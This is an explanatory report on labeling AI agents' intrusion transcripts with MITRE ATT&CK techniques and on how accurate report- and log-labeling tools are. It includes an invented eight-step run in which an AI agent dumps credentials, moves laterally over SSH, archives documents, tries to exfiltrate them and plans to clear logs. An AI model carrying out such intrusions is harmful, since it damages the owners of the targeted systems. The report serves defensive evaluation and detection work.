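# Automatically Labeling AI Agent Intrusion Transcripts with ATT&CK Techniques

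## What is an ATT&CK label on an AI agent's intrusion transcript?

ATT&CK is a public catalog of the ways attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains it, and security teams use it as a shared vocabulary, so that T1046, for example, means the same kind of network scan to every analyst. An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the program executes it on a computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A transcript is the saved record of these commands and outputs, in order. An ATT&CK label on a transcript is a claim that some piece of the agent's behavior is an instance of a technique in the catalog. A labeler is the person, program or other language model that makes that claim.

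### The catalog

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalog's design paper, describes a knowledge base that is built on real-world observations and gives offense and defense a common taxonomy. The catalog is therefore limited to attacks that have happened. MITRE divides it into three matrices: Enterprise, Mobile, and ICS (industrial control systems). Agents that attack ordinary office and server networks fall under Enterprise, which covers Windows, macOS, Linux, cloud and container systems.

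The top level of each matrix consists of tactics, which MITRE defines as the "why" of an action. The Enterprise matrix has fifteen. Reconnaissance and Resource Development cover preparation. The next six are Initial Access (getting in), Execution (running code), Persistence (staying in), Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions), Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the defenders' tools). The other seven are Credential Access (stealing account names and passwords), Discovery (finding out what the network looks like), Lateral Movement (going from one machine to another), Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration (getting data out) and Impact (damaging systems or data).

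Each tactic contains techniques, which are ways of reaching its goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific variants. Procedures are the concrete commands or steps a particular attacker uses. For example, the tactic Credential Access includes the technique OS Credential Dumping (T1003). One of its sub-techniques, T1003.008, covers the Linux files /etc/passwd, which lists the accounts, and /etc/shadow, which holds the password hashes, scrambled forms from which an attacker can try to recover the passwords. One procedure for T1003.008 is to print both files with the standard command for displaying text. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) gives a real example, a password-stealing tool called LaZagne that takes credentials from /etc/shadow.

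The current version of ATT&CK is v20. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix, so a labeler working at the finest level chooses among 706 identifiers. MITRE issues a major version about every six months, so a label means little without its version. Version 20 also adds evidence from AI-assisted attacks. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), the entry for technique T1552, now has a procedure example from an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

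A technique can serve more than one ATT&CK tactic, and neighboring techniques often use the same low-level operations. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* that assigning a single technique to an action seen in isolation is inherently ambiguous. Their example is a command that deletes a folder of logs, which may be routine cleanup on one machine and destruction of evidence on another.

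### What a transcript contains

A transcript alternates between the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls (usually shell commands) and their output. A tool call and its output together form an action, the smallest unit that receives a label. The reasoning often includes a purpose ("find other machines on this network"), and the output often shows whether the command worked.

Most older work on automatic labeling used threat reports rather than transcripts. An analyst writes a threat report in prose after an intrusion, covering the parts that seemed worth reporting. The analyst has already done much of the interpretation, so a sentence such as "the attackers moved to a second server over SSH" nearly contains its own label. But these reports are selective and arrive late. The SolarWinds compromise, for example, came to light in December 2020, after the intruders had spent roughly 14 months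 inside victims' networks. Analysts mapped the campaign to more than 70 techniques, but only by comparing several security companies' reports by hand, months after the first break-in (Lupinacci et al.).

Telemetry consists of the records an attacked system makes of its own processes, files and network connections. It is first-hand evidence, and there is a lot of it. Lupinacci and colleagues recorded a Linux machine at the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system, while they ran 347 small scripted attacks. The average attack left more than 62,000 lines of raw log. They launched each attack with one command, which set off 24 process executions on average.

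An agent that ran the same script would leave one tool call in its transcript, along with whatever the script printed. So a transcript can record much less about effects than telemetry does. It records more about purpose, since kernel records contain no reasoning, and usually more about what the attacker learned. In Lupinacci and colleagues' scheme, for instance, a process that opens a file for writing counts as having written to it, even if it wrote nothing.

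Several groups want labels on such records. Evaluators want to compare agents by how they attack as well as by how far they get. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built practice networks in which an agent must break into several machines in sequence, and collected 5,541 attack trajectories with a record of the milestones reached in each. Among the runs in which an agent broke into the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the path. The milestones show where these runs failed, and technique labels could describe what the agent was trying at the time. Defenders want to know which of an agent's techniques their alarms would catch. They often display the answer as a heatmap, the ATT&CK matrix with the detected techniques colored in, though the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* now promote measures of the depth and quality of detection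 that go beyond the heatmap. AI laboratories want to track misuse of their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) mapped a year of real cases investigated at Anthropic onto ATT&CK, and reports patterns that challenge the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques are more dangerous.

### An invented run of eight steps

Suppose an agent has a shell on a Linux server, under an ordinary user account, with instructions to find and remove confidential documents. It takes eight actions. The table gives a first set of labels for these actions and the tactic each label serves here.

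| Step | What the agent does, and what happens | Label | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for its user name and the version of the operating system, and gets both | T1033 System Owner/User Discovery; T1082 System Information Discovery | Discovery |
| 2 | Scans the local subnet for machines with open ports, and finds a second host that accepts remote logins | T1046 Network Service Discovery | Discovery |
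| 3 | Tries to print /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow in one command; gets the account list and an error in place of the password hashes | T1087.001 Account Discovery: Local Account; T1003.008 OS Credential Dumping: /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow | Discovery; Credential Access |
| 4 | Searches the home directories and finds a private SSH key, a file that can stand in for a password | T1552.004 Unsecured Credentials: Private Keys | Credential Access |
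| 5 | Logs in to the second host with the key | T1021.004 Remote Services: SSH | Lateral Movement |
| 6 | Downloads a script from an outside server to the second host | T1105 Ingress Tool Transfer | Command and Control |
| 7 | Packs a folder of documents into a compressed archive | T1560.001 Archive Collected Data: Archive via Utility | Collection |
| 8 | Tries to upload the archive to an outside server; a firewall blocks the connection | T1048 Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Exfiltration |

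In its reasoning before step 7, the agent also writes that it will clear the system logs on both machines when it finishes, but it never does. The label for clearing them would have been T1685.006, which MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) defines as clearing Linux or Mac system logs. Older datasets label the same behavior T1070.002.

MITRE's notes for v20 list no Enterprise technique as revoked or deprecated, so identifiers that were valid just before the release remain valid. Some of the choices are debatable, though. Step 2 finds machines as well as services, so Remote System Discovery, T1018, would also fit. For step 5, MITRE's *Remote Services* describes SSH logins as a use of Valid Accounts, which is a separate technique. All eight actions run through a Unix shell, which has its own ATT&CK entry under Execution. A labeler that takes that entry literally will correctly attach it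 to every line of every Linux transcript, but the label will add almost no information.

Step 3 is the hardest to label. Any user may read /etc/passwd, but by default only root, the administrator account, may read /etc/shadow. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1003.008 /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow*, which reproduces the catalog's entry, describes adversaries who "attempt to" dump the files and adds that cracking the passwords requires both. The agent tried to dump both files but got only /etc/passwd, so it could not crack the passwords.

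The same agent behavior can yield different technique counts depending on the labeling rule. The table includes attempts but not plans, which gives ten different techniques for this run. Counting only successful attempts removes T1003.008 and T1048, leaving eight. Counting announced intentions as well as attempts adds log clearing, for a total of eleven.

### Choices that every labeling scheme makes

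The first choice is whether to label each action, a group of neighboring actions, or the whole run. Lupinacci and colleagues label whole sessions of two to thirty actions. Each session has exactly one correct technique, because their attacks come from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of test scripts that each carry out one ATT&CK technique. The eight-step run has no single correct technique, so one label for all of it would discard most of what happened. A single action, however, can lack the context needed to label it. Administrators archive folders every day, and step 7 counts as Archive Collected Data largely because of the theft attempted in step 8. Grouping the two steps would give a labeler that evidence, but someone would then have to decide where each group begins and ends.

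A scheme must also specify how many labels a unit can have. If each action can have only one, a labeler can assign at most eight of the ten labels in the table, because steps 1 and 3 have two each. If an action can have several, the labeler must also decide how many to assign, and a cautious labeler and a generous one will produce very different lists from the same transcript.

Whether a label is correct also depends on the level of detail. Suppose the correct label for step 3 is T1003.008, but a labeler gives it T1003.007, which covers reading passwords from the memory of running programs on Linux. The labeler has the right technique, T1003, but the wrong sub-technique. An accuracy figure without a stated level is therefore hard to interpret. Lupinacci and colleagues report exact matches separately for the 214 of their tests whose correct label is a sub-technique.

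The last choice is whether a labeler can answer "no technique". Lupinacci and colleagues don't need that option because they give their system only periods in which they know an attack took place. Agent transcripts also include actions that fit no technique, such as correcting typing errors, rereading notes, listing the agent's own working folder and waiting for slow commands. If the eight actions sat among twelve of this kind, and a labeler had to attach exactly one technique to each of the twenty, at least twelve of its labels would be wrong.

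### Scoring a labeler

Scoring a labeler means comparing its output with ground truth, the labels taken as correct. Suppose the ten labels in the table are the ground truth, and an automatic labeler assigns nine labels, seven of them correct. It misses T1082 in step 1 and T1087.001 in step 3. It wrongly adds T1685.006 to step 7 because it takes the agent's remark about the logs as true. In step 8 it labels the upload as a download, assigning T1105 instead of T1048. This is an understandable error because, as Lupinacci and colleagues point out, the two techniques often rely on similar network tools.

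Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, here 7 of 9, or 78%. Recall is the share of correct labels that the labeler assigned, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Each is easy to raise at the other's expense: a labeler that assigns only what it is sure of gains precision, and one that assigns everything in sight gains recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

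which comes to 0.74 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a labeler cannot earn a high F1 with recall alone.

These figures are micro averages, which pool all the labels and count each one equally. A macro average computes the score for each technique separately and then averages those scores, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. If a run has 90 network scans and 10 searches for keys, and a labeler recognizes every scan but no key search, its micro recall is 90% and its macro recall is 50%. Macro averages also depend on which techniques are included. In the eight-step run, macro F1 is 0.67 over the ten ground-truth techniques, but 0.61 if the average also includes log clearing, which only the labeler assigned and which scores zero.

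Some labelers return a ranked list of guesses, and these need other measures. Hit rate at 5, or HR@5, is the share of cases in which the correct technique is among the five best guesses. With N cases,

HR@5 = 100 × (number of cases with the correct technique in the first five places) / N.

Suppose a labeler makes five guesses for each of eight cases, and each case has one correct technique. It ranks the correct technique first in four cases and second in two, and misses it in the other two. HR@5 is then 6 of 8, or 75%, while the hit rate for the first guess alone is 50%. Mean reciprocal rank, which Lupinacci and colleagues also report, is the average score per case, with 1 point for ranking the correct technique first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Here it is 5 points over 8 cases, or 0.63. A high HR@5 is useful to an analyst who will choose from the list. It is weak evidence that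 a labeler can run unattended, because with one correct technique per case, four of every five guesses are wrong even when HR@5 is perfect.

Unlike the scores above, which all measure the labeler, technique coverage measures the agent. It is the number or share of ATT&CK techniques that the agent is labeled as using at least once. In the table, the agent covers 10 of 227 techniques (4.4%), spread over six of the fifteen tactics. The sub-techniques in the table belong to ten different parent techniques, so the count is the same at either level. The percentage is of limited use because many of the 227 techniques apply only to Windows or cloud services, and an agent on two Linux machines could not have used them.

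Labeling errors also affect coverage differently from precision and recall. The imperfect labeler above would report eight techniques. It missed three real ones and added a false one. Its mistake in step 8 added nothing to the count because T1105 was already on the list from step 6.

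## How accurate are the tools that find techniques in threat reports?

The best reported F1 scores for labeling threat reports range from about 0.3 to almost 0.9, and a good part of that range comes from differences between the test sets rather than the tools. Researchers wanted automatic labeling because security teams had far more reports than analysts could map by hand. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which organizations received an average of 60,000 security blog posts a month.

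Early systems used rules. TTPDrill (2017) parsed the grammar of each sentence and looked for matches in a hand-built list of threat actions. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTI2TTP* that such lists cannot keep up with the ways reports describe attacks. Other researchers turned to classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. *Automated Retrieval of ATT&CK Tactics and Techniques for Cyber Threat Reports* (2020) introduced rcATT, a classifier that listed the tactics and techniques in a whole report. It used ATT&CK's links between tactics and techniques to reduce false positives. But a label on a whole report does not show an analyst which sentence supports it, and most later classifiers work on single sentences.

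### TRAM

The most widely used dataset in this field comes from TRAM, the Threat Report ATT&CK Mapper, a tool from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The Center's *Threat Report Attack Mapper V1* describes the first version as an open-source platform that predicts techniques from prose reports and lets analysts check the predictions and train the models. That version's training labels applied to whole sentences.

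The simplest classifier for such a task is logistic regression. For each technique, the model learns a weight for every word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)),

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the sentence's n words and b is a constant. The word "registry" would have a high weight for Modify Registry (T1112), for instance. In this form the method is fast but ignores word order, so "the malware changed the registry" and "the registry changed the malware" get the same probability.

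The second version replaced both the data and the model. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in the project, the team collected 150 new reports and marked the exact phrases that described a technique. Software can turn phrase labels into sentence labels, but not the reverse. The resulting dataset had over 4,000 labeled sentences covering 50 techniques from version 13 of ATT&CK. The team considered the language models GPT-2 and BERT, which learns by predicting missing words in text, before choosing SciBERT, a variant of BERT trained on scientific writing. They then fine-tuned SciBERT (trained it further) on the labeled sentences to assign each new sentence to one of the 50 techniques and give a confidence level.

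TRAM's 50 labels cover about 7% of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK v20. They are the techniques that analysts observed most often, which is sensible for a tool meant to save time on ordinary reports. For a sentence about any other technique, TRAM can only return nothing or a wrong label, so its output can't show that an attacker used only common techniques.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls the current version of its *Threat Report ATT&CK Mapper (TRAM)* "measurably effective", but an outside test was less encouraging. In *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports*, Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) ran TRAM's fine-tuned SciBERT model on reports from a different dataset. F1 was just over 0.4, even though they excluded techniques outside the 50 that TRAM covers. They attribute the low score to overfitting,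 in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data, and class imbalance, in which a few techniques supply most of the examples.

To correct the imbalance, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write extra sentences for rare techniques and removed some sentences for common ones. They also had GPT-3.5 summarize each report before classification. The median F1 rose by about seven percentage points. The best retrained model had an F1 of 0.92 on File Deletion (T1070.004), which had 76 test sentences. For Lateral Tool Transfer (T1570), which had 16 test sentences, every label it assigned was correct, but it found only 31% of the cases.

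### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

By 2025 there were dozens of tools and no good way to rank them. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers and identified and re-implemented 16 basic language-processing methods. They sorted the approaches into three families. Named entity recognition (NER), an advanced form of rule-based word search, picks out terms such as "modify" and "Windows Registry" and matches them to techniques. Classification uses models like BERT. In generation, a large language model writes the technique identifiers, with or without fine-tuning.

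The published scores were not comparable because each team had typically used its own dataset, version of the label list and manual adjustments, and often had not released its code. Büchel and colleagues ran all their tests on two public datasets with sentence labels: the second version of TRAM and *AnnoCTR* (2024). For *AnnoCTR*, an expert annotated 120 reports, including techniques that the text only implies. Büchel and colleagues also distinguished closed-set tests, in which the developer knows beforehand which techniques can appear, from open-set tests, in which any ATT&CK technique can appear and nobody may tune the model to the test data. Most papers had reported only closed-set results.

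Fine-tuned language models and BERT-like classifiers did best in the closed-set tests. Haque and colleagues later reran the same methods and reported a highest F1 of 0.725 on single reports. In the open-set tests, the older rule-based search outperformed both newer families. A likely reason is that it needs no training examples, whereas a classifier has few or none for most techniques in the catalog. Performance generally fell as the number of possible techniques grew.

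The study gives good evidence that closed-set scores overstate performance in realistic use, but hardly any evidence about the large models of 2026. Its generative model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model even when the study appeared, and it was unstable. In some runs it got stuck in a loop and listed every ATT&CK identifier, which raised its recall and ruined its precision. Büchel and colleagues also warn that their experiments are meant for comparing methods, and that the absolute values matter less.

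They concluded that no existing approach was reliable enough for fully automatic use. They attributed this partly to the catalog, in which some techniques differ only in purpose. Malware may add an entry to the Windows registry to start again after a reboot (T1547.001, Registry Run Keys) or to change a setting (T1112, Modify Registry), and one sentence often isn't enough to tell which.

### Too few examples of most techniques

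The other obstacle was a shortage of examples for many techniques. AnnoCTR covers 118 techniques, more than twice as many as TRAM, but its rarest techniques have one to five examples each, about two on average. Haque and colleagues decided against training on their own collection of reports because 55 of its 82 techniques appeared five times or fewer. A model trained on data like this can get a decent micro-averaged score by doing well on only the common techniques.

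One response is to generate more training examples. *TTPXHunter* (2024) expanded 10,906 sentences to 39,296, covering 193 techniques, by masking words and filling them in with a language model trained on security text. Sentences reworded this way vary the vocabulary but don't describe new ways of carrying out a technique. Büchel and colleagues tested this general kind of data augmentation and found only a small improvement.

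Another response is to recover existing labels. Many datasets label whole documents without marking which sentence describes each technique, and others use the short, generic descriptions in the ATT&CK catalog instead of real reports. *CTI-HAL* (2025) describes both problems and offers a new hand-annotated dataset. *Making the Most of Fragmented Supervision* proposes finding the sentences that match document-level labels and translating labels that a benchmark would otherwise discard. Together, these steps improved sentence classification by 3.9% to 12.1%.

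*What Are Adversaries Doing?* (Tamanna, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found much the same weaknesses in 80 peer-reviewed studies published between 2015 and mid-2025. Many used a single or narrow dataset, and many relied on data or code that outsiders could not obtain. Many also simplified the task, for example by allowing only one technique per sentence. A sentence about an attacker who steals a password and logs in with it describes at least two techniques, so this simplification removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

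### Proposing techniques first and checking them afterwards

A language model that reads a report and lists its techniques in one response has to search widely and judge strictly at the same time. *CTI2TTP* separates the two jobs into four stages:

1. **Extraction.** A language model breaks the report into short descriptions of single behaviors, keeping file paths, commands and tool names.
2. **Localization.** An ordinary program finds the passage, at most five sentences long, that best matches the words of each behavior. Very common words count for less, and matching phrases count for more.
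3. **Proposal.** The language model suggests five different techniques for each behavior, erring on the side of too many.
4. **Verification.** The model compares each suggestion with the passage and with MITRE's official description of the technique, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. Suggestions that score at least 0.7 become labels.

Cheng and colleagues give examples from real reports. In one, attackers copied an administrator's permissions to a guest account and then ran a password-dumping tool. Without the extraction stage, the system found the password dumping but missed the permission change, which is Account Manipulation (T1098). In another, the model proposed Proxy (T1090) because the attackers had used fake network addresses. Verification rejected the label because the passage didn't describe traffic passing through an intermediary.

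With GPT-4o as its language model, the pipeline reached 82% precision, 96% recall and an F1 of 0.87 on 150 full reports covering 125 parent techniques. These averages count each report equally. GPT-4o alone, prompted to reason step by step, had an F1 of 0.58, and TTPDrill had 0.07. Removing verification lowered precision by 27 points, and removing extraction lowered recall by 19 points. On the 66 techniques with fewer than five occurrences, the pipeline's F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o alone. The pipeline needs only the catalog's description of a rare technique, with no training examples.

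The gain depends heavily on the model, however. Cheng and colleagues ran the same pipeline, with the same settings, on five others.

| Language model | F1 in one response | F1 with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The pipeline raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.29 and the other models' by at most 0.13, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose F1 fell. Gemini accepted too many of its own suggestions, and raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 brought its F1 to 0.71. The F1 of 0.87 comes from one model with one threshold, so a team using the pipeline with a different model would probably get an F1 closer to 0.7. The pipeline costs about 20 times as much as a single response, but still only $0.23 per report.

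Cheng and colleagues ran a second test on 21 TRAM reports whose labels human annotators had corrected. CTI2TTP scored 0.76 and GPT-4o alone scored 0.13, much worse than it did on the new reports. The reason is unclear, but the test format may matter more than the difficulty of the text, since TRAM comes as separate sentences and the team combined the predictions afterwards.

A study with a different set of reports shows how much the reference labels matter. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also gathers evidence, retrieves candidate techniques and checks them. In a test against 11 other methods on 55 malware reports, the system came first with an F1 of just 0.31 for exact identifiers and 0.39 for parent techniques. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 0.27 at the parent level, compared with 0.44 in Cheng and colleagues' test.

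The two test sets were labeled differently. Cheng and colleagues had two people annotate every sentence of each report, with a third to settle disagreements. She and colleagues used the techniques for which MITRE cites each report in ATT&CK's malware entries. MITRE doesn't have to cite a report for every technique it describes, and She and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may omit behaviors. If a tool correctly finds an omitted technique, the answer is counted as wrong and lowers the tool's precision. Incomplete candidate lists also contribute to the low scores. MEVINCE's fullest lists, at 50 candidates per report, contained 64% of the correct parent techniques, and verification cannot restore the missing ones. The corresponding figure for CTI2TTP was 97%.

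### Several reports on one attack

All of these tests treat each report as complete, but one report rarely covers a whole attack. Haque and colleagues took 90 reports on three incidents: the SolarWinds compromise, the XZ Utils backdoor and the Log4j vulnerability. They reran 29 configurations of the methods from Büchel and colleagues' study and pooled the results for each incident. If a method found T1078 and T1027 in one report and T1027 and T1195 in another, the pooled result was T1078, T1027 and T1195. They left out reports that printed ATT&CK identifiers, since a tool could simply copy them.

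Pooling reports on the same attack raised F1 by about 26%. The best method reached an F1 of 0.79 for SolarWinds but only 0.55 for XZ Utils. Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports, presumably because later reports repeated known techniques and gave the methods more chances to add false ones. Up to a third of the misclassifications confused techniques with similar descriptions, and about 79% of those pairs shared a tactic. Such a mistake can still identify the attacker's goal correctly but lead a defender to the wrong countermeasure. The best method identified only 77% of the defensive measures associated with the correct labels.

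### Why these scores do not carry over to transcripts

A tool that labels sentences in a threat report only has to match one description of a behavior to another, because an analyst has already interpreted the events. With a transcript, the tool has to infer the behavior from commands and their output.

In step 7 of the eight-step run, the agent packs a folder of documents into an archive. An analyst might write, "The attackers compressed the stolen documents before sending them to their own server." A sentence classifier with Archive via Utility (T1560.001) among its labels should label this sentence correctly, because it contains the action, the theft and the purpose. The transcript has only a command such as `tar -czf docs.tgz documents/`, which prints nothing when it works and contains none of the words that a classifier would have learned from reports.

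Step 3 has the opposite problem, too much text. The agent runs `cat /etc/passwd /etc/shadow` and gets back a line for every account on the machine, followed by an error message for the second file. The account lines, such as `root:x:0:0:root:/root:/bin/bash`, contain no sentences, so a program that splits text at full stops would pass the whole block to the classifier as one very long sentence. If the program splits at line breaks, the classifier gets each line without the command that produced it. The error line includes the name /etc/shadow, so a classifier that has learned to associate that name with password dumping could assign T1003.008 to an error showing that the dump failed. An analyst would probably have written that the attempt failed, or left it out.

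The agent's reasoning is prose, so it should be easier for a sentence classifier to label. But reports mostly describe finished events, so a classifier trained on them could well label the agent's plan to clear the system logs as log clearing, even though the agent never carried it out.

Systems like CTI2TTP are more flexible, but their rules are also written for reports. The verification instructions forbid the model to rely on common knowledge and require the passage itself to reflect the main points of the technique's definition. This is a good defense against invented labels in prose. Applied literally to step 7, however, it would reject the correct label, because a reader needs outside knowledge to know that `tar` makes archives. Cheng and colleagues found a similar error in reports, where verification wrongly rejected Process Injection (T1055) for a sentence that named a Windows function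 used to run malicious code, because the passage did not say that the code ran inside another process. A different instruction might solve this, but then the published precision would no longer apply.

Technical language is probably not the main difficulty for these tools. Haque and colleagues found that the tools did better on long, technical reports than on short ones, even though the long reports were harder to read. However, those reports also explain their technical details.

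Transcripts also differ from reports in how much of their material shows a technique, which affects a classifier's precision. The 21 corrected TRAM reports have 665 technique labels in 2,066 sentences, so fewer than a third of the sentences have a label. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of the sentences or actions that show a technique and wrongly labels 10% of those that do not. In a report of 100 sentences, 30 of which describe a technique, it assigns 24 correct labels and 7 wrong ones, for a precision of 77%. In a transcript of 100 actions, where the agent spends most of its time fixing scripts and only 10 actions show a technique, it assigns 8 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. Its precision falls to 47%, even though its error rates are the same. An agent may also run a network scan forty times where an analyst would describe it once, so a classifier that mislabels the command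 will make the same mistake forty times.

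## How do language models label commands and logs?

Most current systems have a language model propose several techniques for each piece of a record and then check the proposals against the evidence. In a test on 347 scripted Linux attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 included the correct technique in its five guesses in 91% of cases. The best model that a defender could run on its own hardware did so in 67%, and the models' first guesses were correct less often.

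### Early work on honeypots

Much of the early work used commands from honeypots, decoy computers that record what an intruder types. Boffa and colleagues' *LogPrécis* (2023) used CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on program code, to assign an ATT&CK tactic to every word of a Unix session. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs*, by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that LogPrécis was over 90% accurate, but choosing among tactics is much easier than among techniques. The paper also describes SYNAPSE, a honeypot whose classifier mapped attacker activity to ATT&CK with 75% precision and 68% recall, and a GPT-4 prompt by Ozkok and colleagues that labeled logs with techniques at 72.46% accuracy. These scores come from different data, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

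Honeypot sessions are also a poor substitute for an agent's run. In one deployment that Bridges and colleagues cite, 99.2% of the activity came from simple scanning scripts. Even with the best language model as the decoy, sessions with any interaction averaged fewer than six commands.

### From a record to a label

Labeling starts with splitting the record into units. The prompt in *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks from evidence, requires one main action and one purpose per unit. Repeated log lines for the same action stay together, so forty identical scans would form one unit, but commands with different target files become separate units. In the eight-step run, step 1 splits into a user name query and a system version query, and step 3 splits into one unit for /etc/passwd and one for /etc/shadow. The run then has ten units with one label each.

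However, small units lose context, such as the upload that explains the archive in step 7. In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o split human attackers' notes into actions and judged each action together with its neighbors. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) describes a system that also gives the model the techniques it has already inferred. This helps the model follow an attack across stages, but an early wrong label could mislead it about later stages.

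The next step is to condense each unit. In *LADE*, Gwak, Strier and colleagues have the model describe a command in the style of an ATT&CK entry before labeling it. The description is closer to the catalog's prose than a raw command such as the `tar` line in step 7.

The model then proposes candidate techniques, but it tends to assign too many without a separate check. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a malware function that removes the hooks security software uses to watch other programs. Claude correctly named Impair Defenses (T1562), but it also named four techniques that the function did not show.

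Retrieval adds ATT&CK definitions to the prompt. A program turns the unit and each definition into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then selects the definitions whose vectors are closest to the unit's. Some systems retrieve definitions before the model proposes anything, and others use them only for checking. Vector similarity can be superficial, though. When Xuan and colleagues searched for code matching Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041), which covers sending stolen data over the attacker's existing control connection, one of the top results was a function that also involves networking but floods a target with traffic instead of stealing data.

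Checking a candidate against its definition doesn't always remove the error either. Xuan and colleagues gave the model the definition of Indicator Removal (T1070), which covers deleting traces of an attack, and asked whether it applied to the unhooking function. The model accepted the label, apparently because both involve removing something. Their system therefore adds a reasoning guide for each technique and lets the model fetch related code when one function isn't enough. Fetching related code addresses the same problem as step 7. Without context, the model rejected Data Staged (T1074) for a function that saved stolen browser cookies to a file, because nothing in the function showed that the data would leave the machine.

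With both additions, precision was 93.25% and recall was 93.81% on single functions, and precision was 87.37% on real malware samples. This is good evidence for checking candidates one at a time against specific criteria, but a guide written for malware code may not suit an agent's commands.

Finally, a program validates the output. The pipeline in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) extracts the structured list from GPT-5.1's response and discards entries without a technique identifier or a tactic. Entries that pass this check can still be wrong, so the program should also look up each identifier in the right version of ATT&CK and compare the names. In the same study, human annotators reviewed the candidates and searched separately for techniques the model had missed, which a review of the candidates alone would not have found.

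### Rebuilding an attack from kernel events

Lupinacci and colleagues built Trace2ATT&CK for attacks in which a single typed command starts programs that carry out the rest. The shell history doesn't show what those programs did, so the system first has to reconstruct their actions.

The system records events with eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. These events show when a process starts, opens or deletes a file, or makes a network connection. A preprocessor removes events that the monitoring tools caused.

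The system then builds a provenance graph, which shows what caused what. Its nodes are processes, commands, files and network addresses. Each link means that a process started another process, ran a command, read, wrote or deleted a file, or made or accepted a connection. The system finds the attacker's shell and follows every process that the shell started, directly or indirectly. In step 3, the graph would connect the shell to a `cat` process and that process to /etc/passwd.

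This graph is often too large for a language model, so the system reduces it to an execution graph containing only processes and commands. The commands usually still include file names and network addresses. The system merges repeated commands into one entry with a count. If the result is still longer than 15,000 characters, it keeps only the program name and options of each command. This suits repetitive attacks, but it can delete the evidence for a label. For example, `cat /etc/passwd /etc/shadow` would shrink to `cat`, which doesn't show which files were read.

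The language model receives the graph as text and returns five candidate labels in order of confidence. Each has a tactic, an identifier, a confidence value between 0 and 1, and an explanation that must refer to the whole sequence rather than a single command.

### Results with local and frontier models

Telemetry from a real incident can contain passwords, and it shows outsiders which defenses failed. Lupinacci and colleagues therefore tested seven models that defenders can run locally. They used the Atomic Red Team tests and masked any technique identifiers in the commands.

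They used three prompts. The plain prompt had only the instructions and the graph. The second also listed the identifier and name of every technique. The retrieval prompt replaced that list with the five most relevant passages from ATT&CK's descriptions, selected to differ from one another. The table shows HR@5, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | Technique: plain | Technique: name list | Technique: retrieval | Exact sub-technique: plain | Exact sub-technique: name list | Exact sub-technique: retrieval |
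|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 65 | 67 | 33 | 44 | 46 |
| gemma-4-31b | 55 | 64 | 65 | 31 | 36 | 32 |
| foundation-sec-8b | 49 | 56 | 51 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| qwen3.5-9b | 43 | 51 | 50 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44 | 47 | 47 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 35 | 40 | 38 | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| deepseek-r1-32b | 30 | 38 | 37 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

The best local results were 66.57% for techniques and 46.26% for exact sub-techniques, both from gpt-oss-120b with retrieval. The name list and retrieval each helped every model at both levels. The smaller model foundation-sec-8b, which has specialized training on security text, beat llama-3.3-70b throughout despite having about a ninth of the parameters. The percentages exclude answers in an invalid format, which slightly inflates foundation-sec-8b's scores, since it gave 20 such answers with retrieval.

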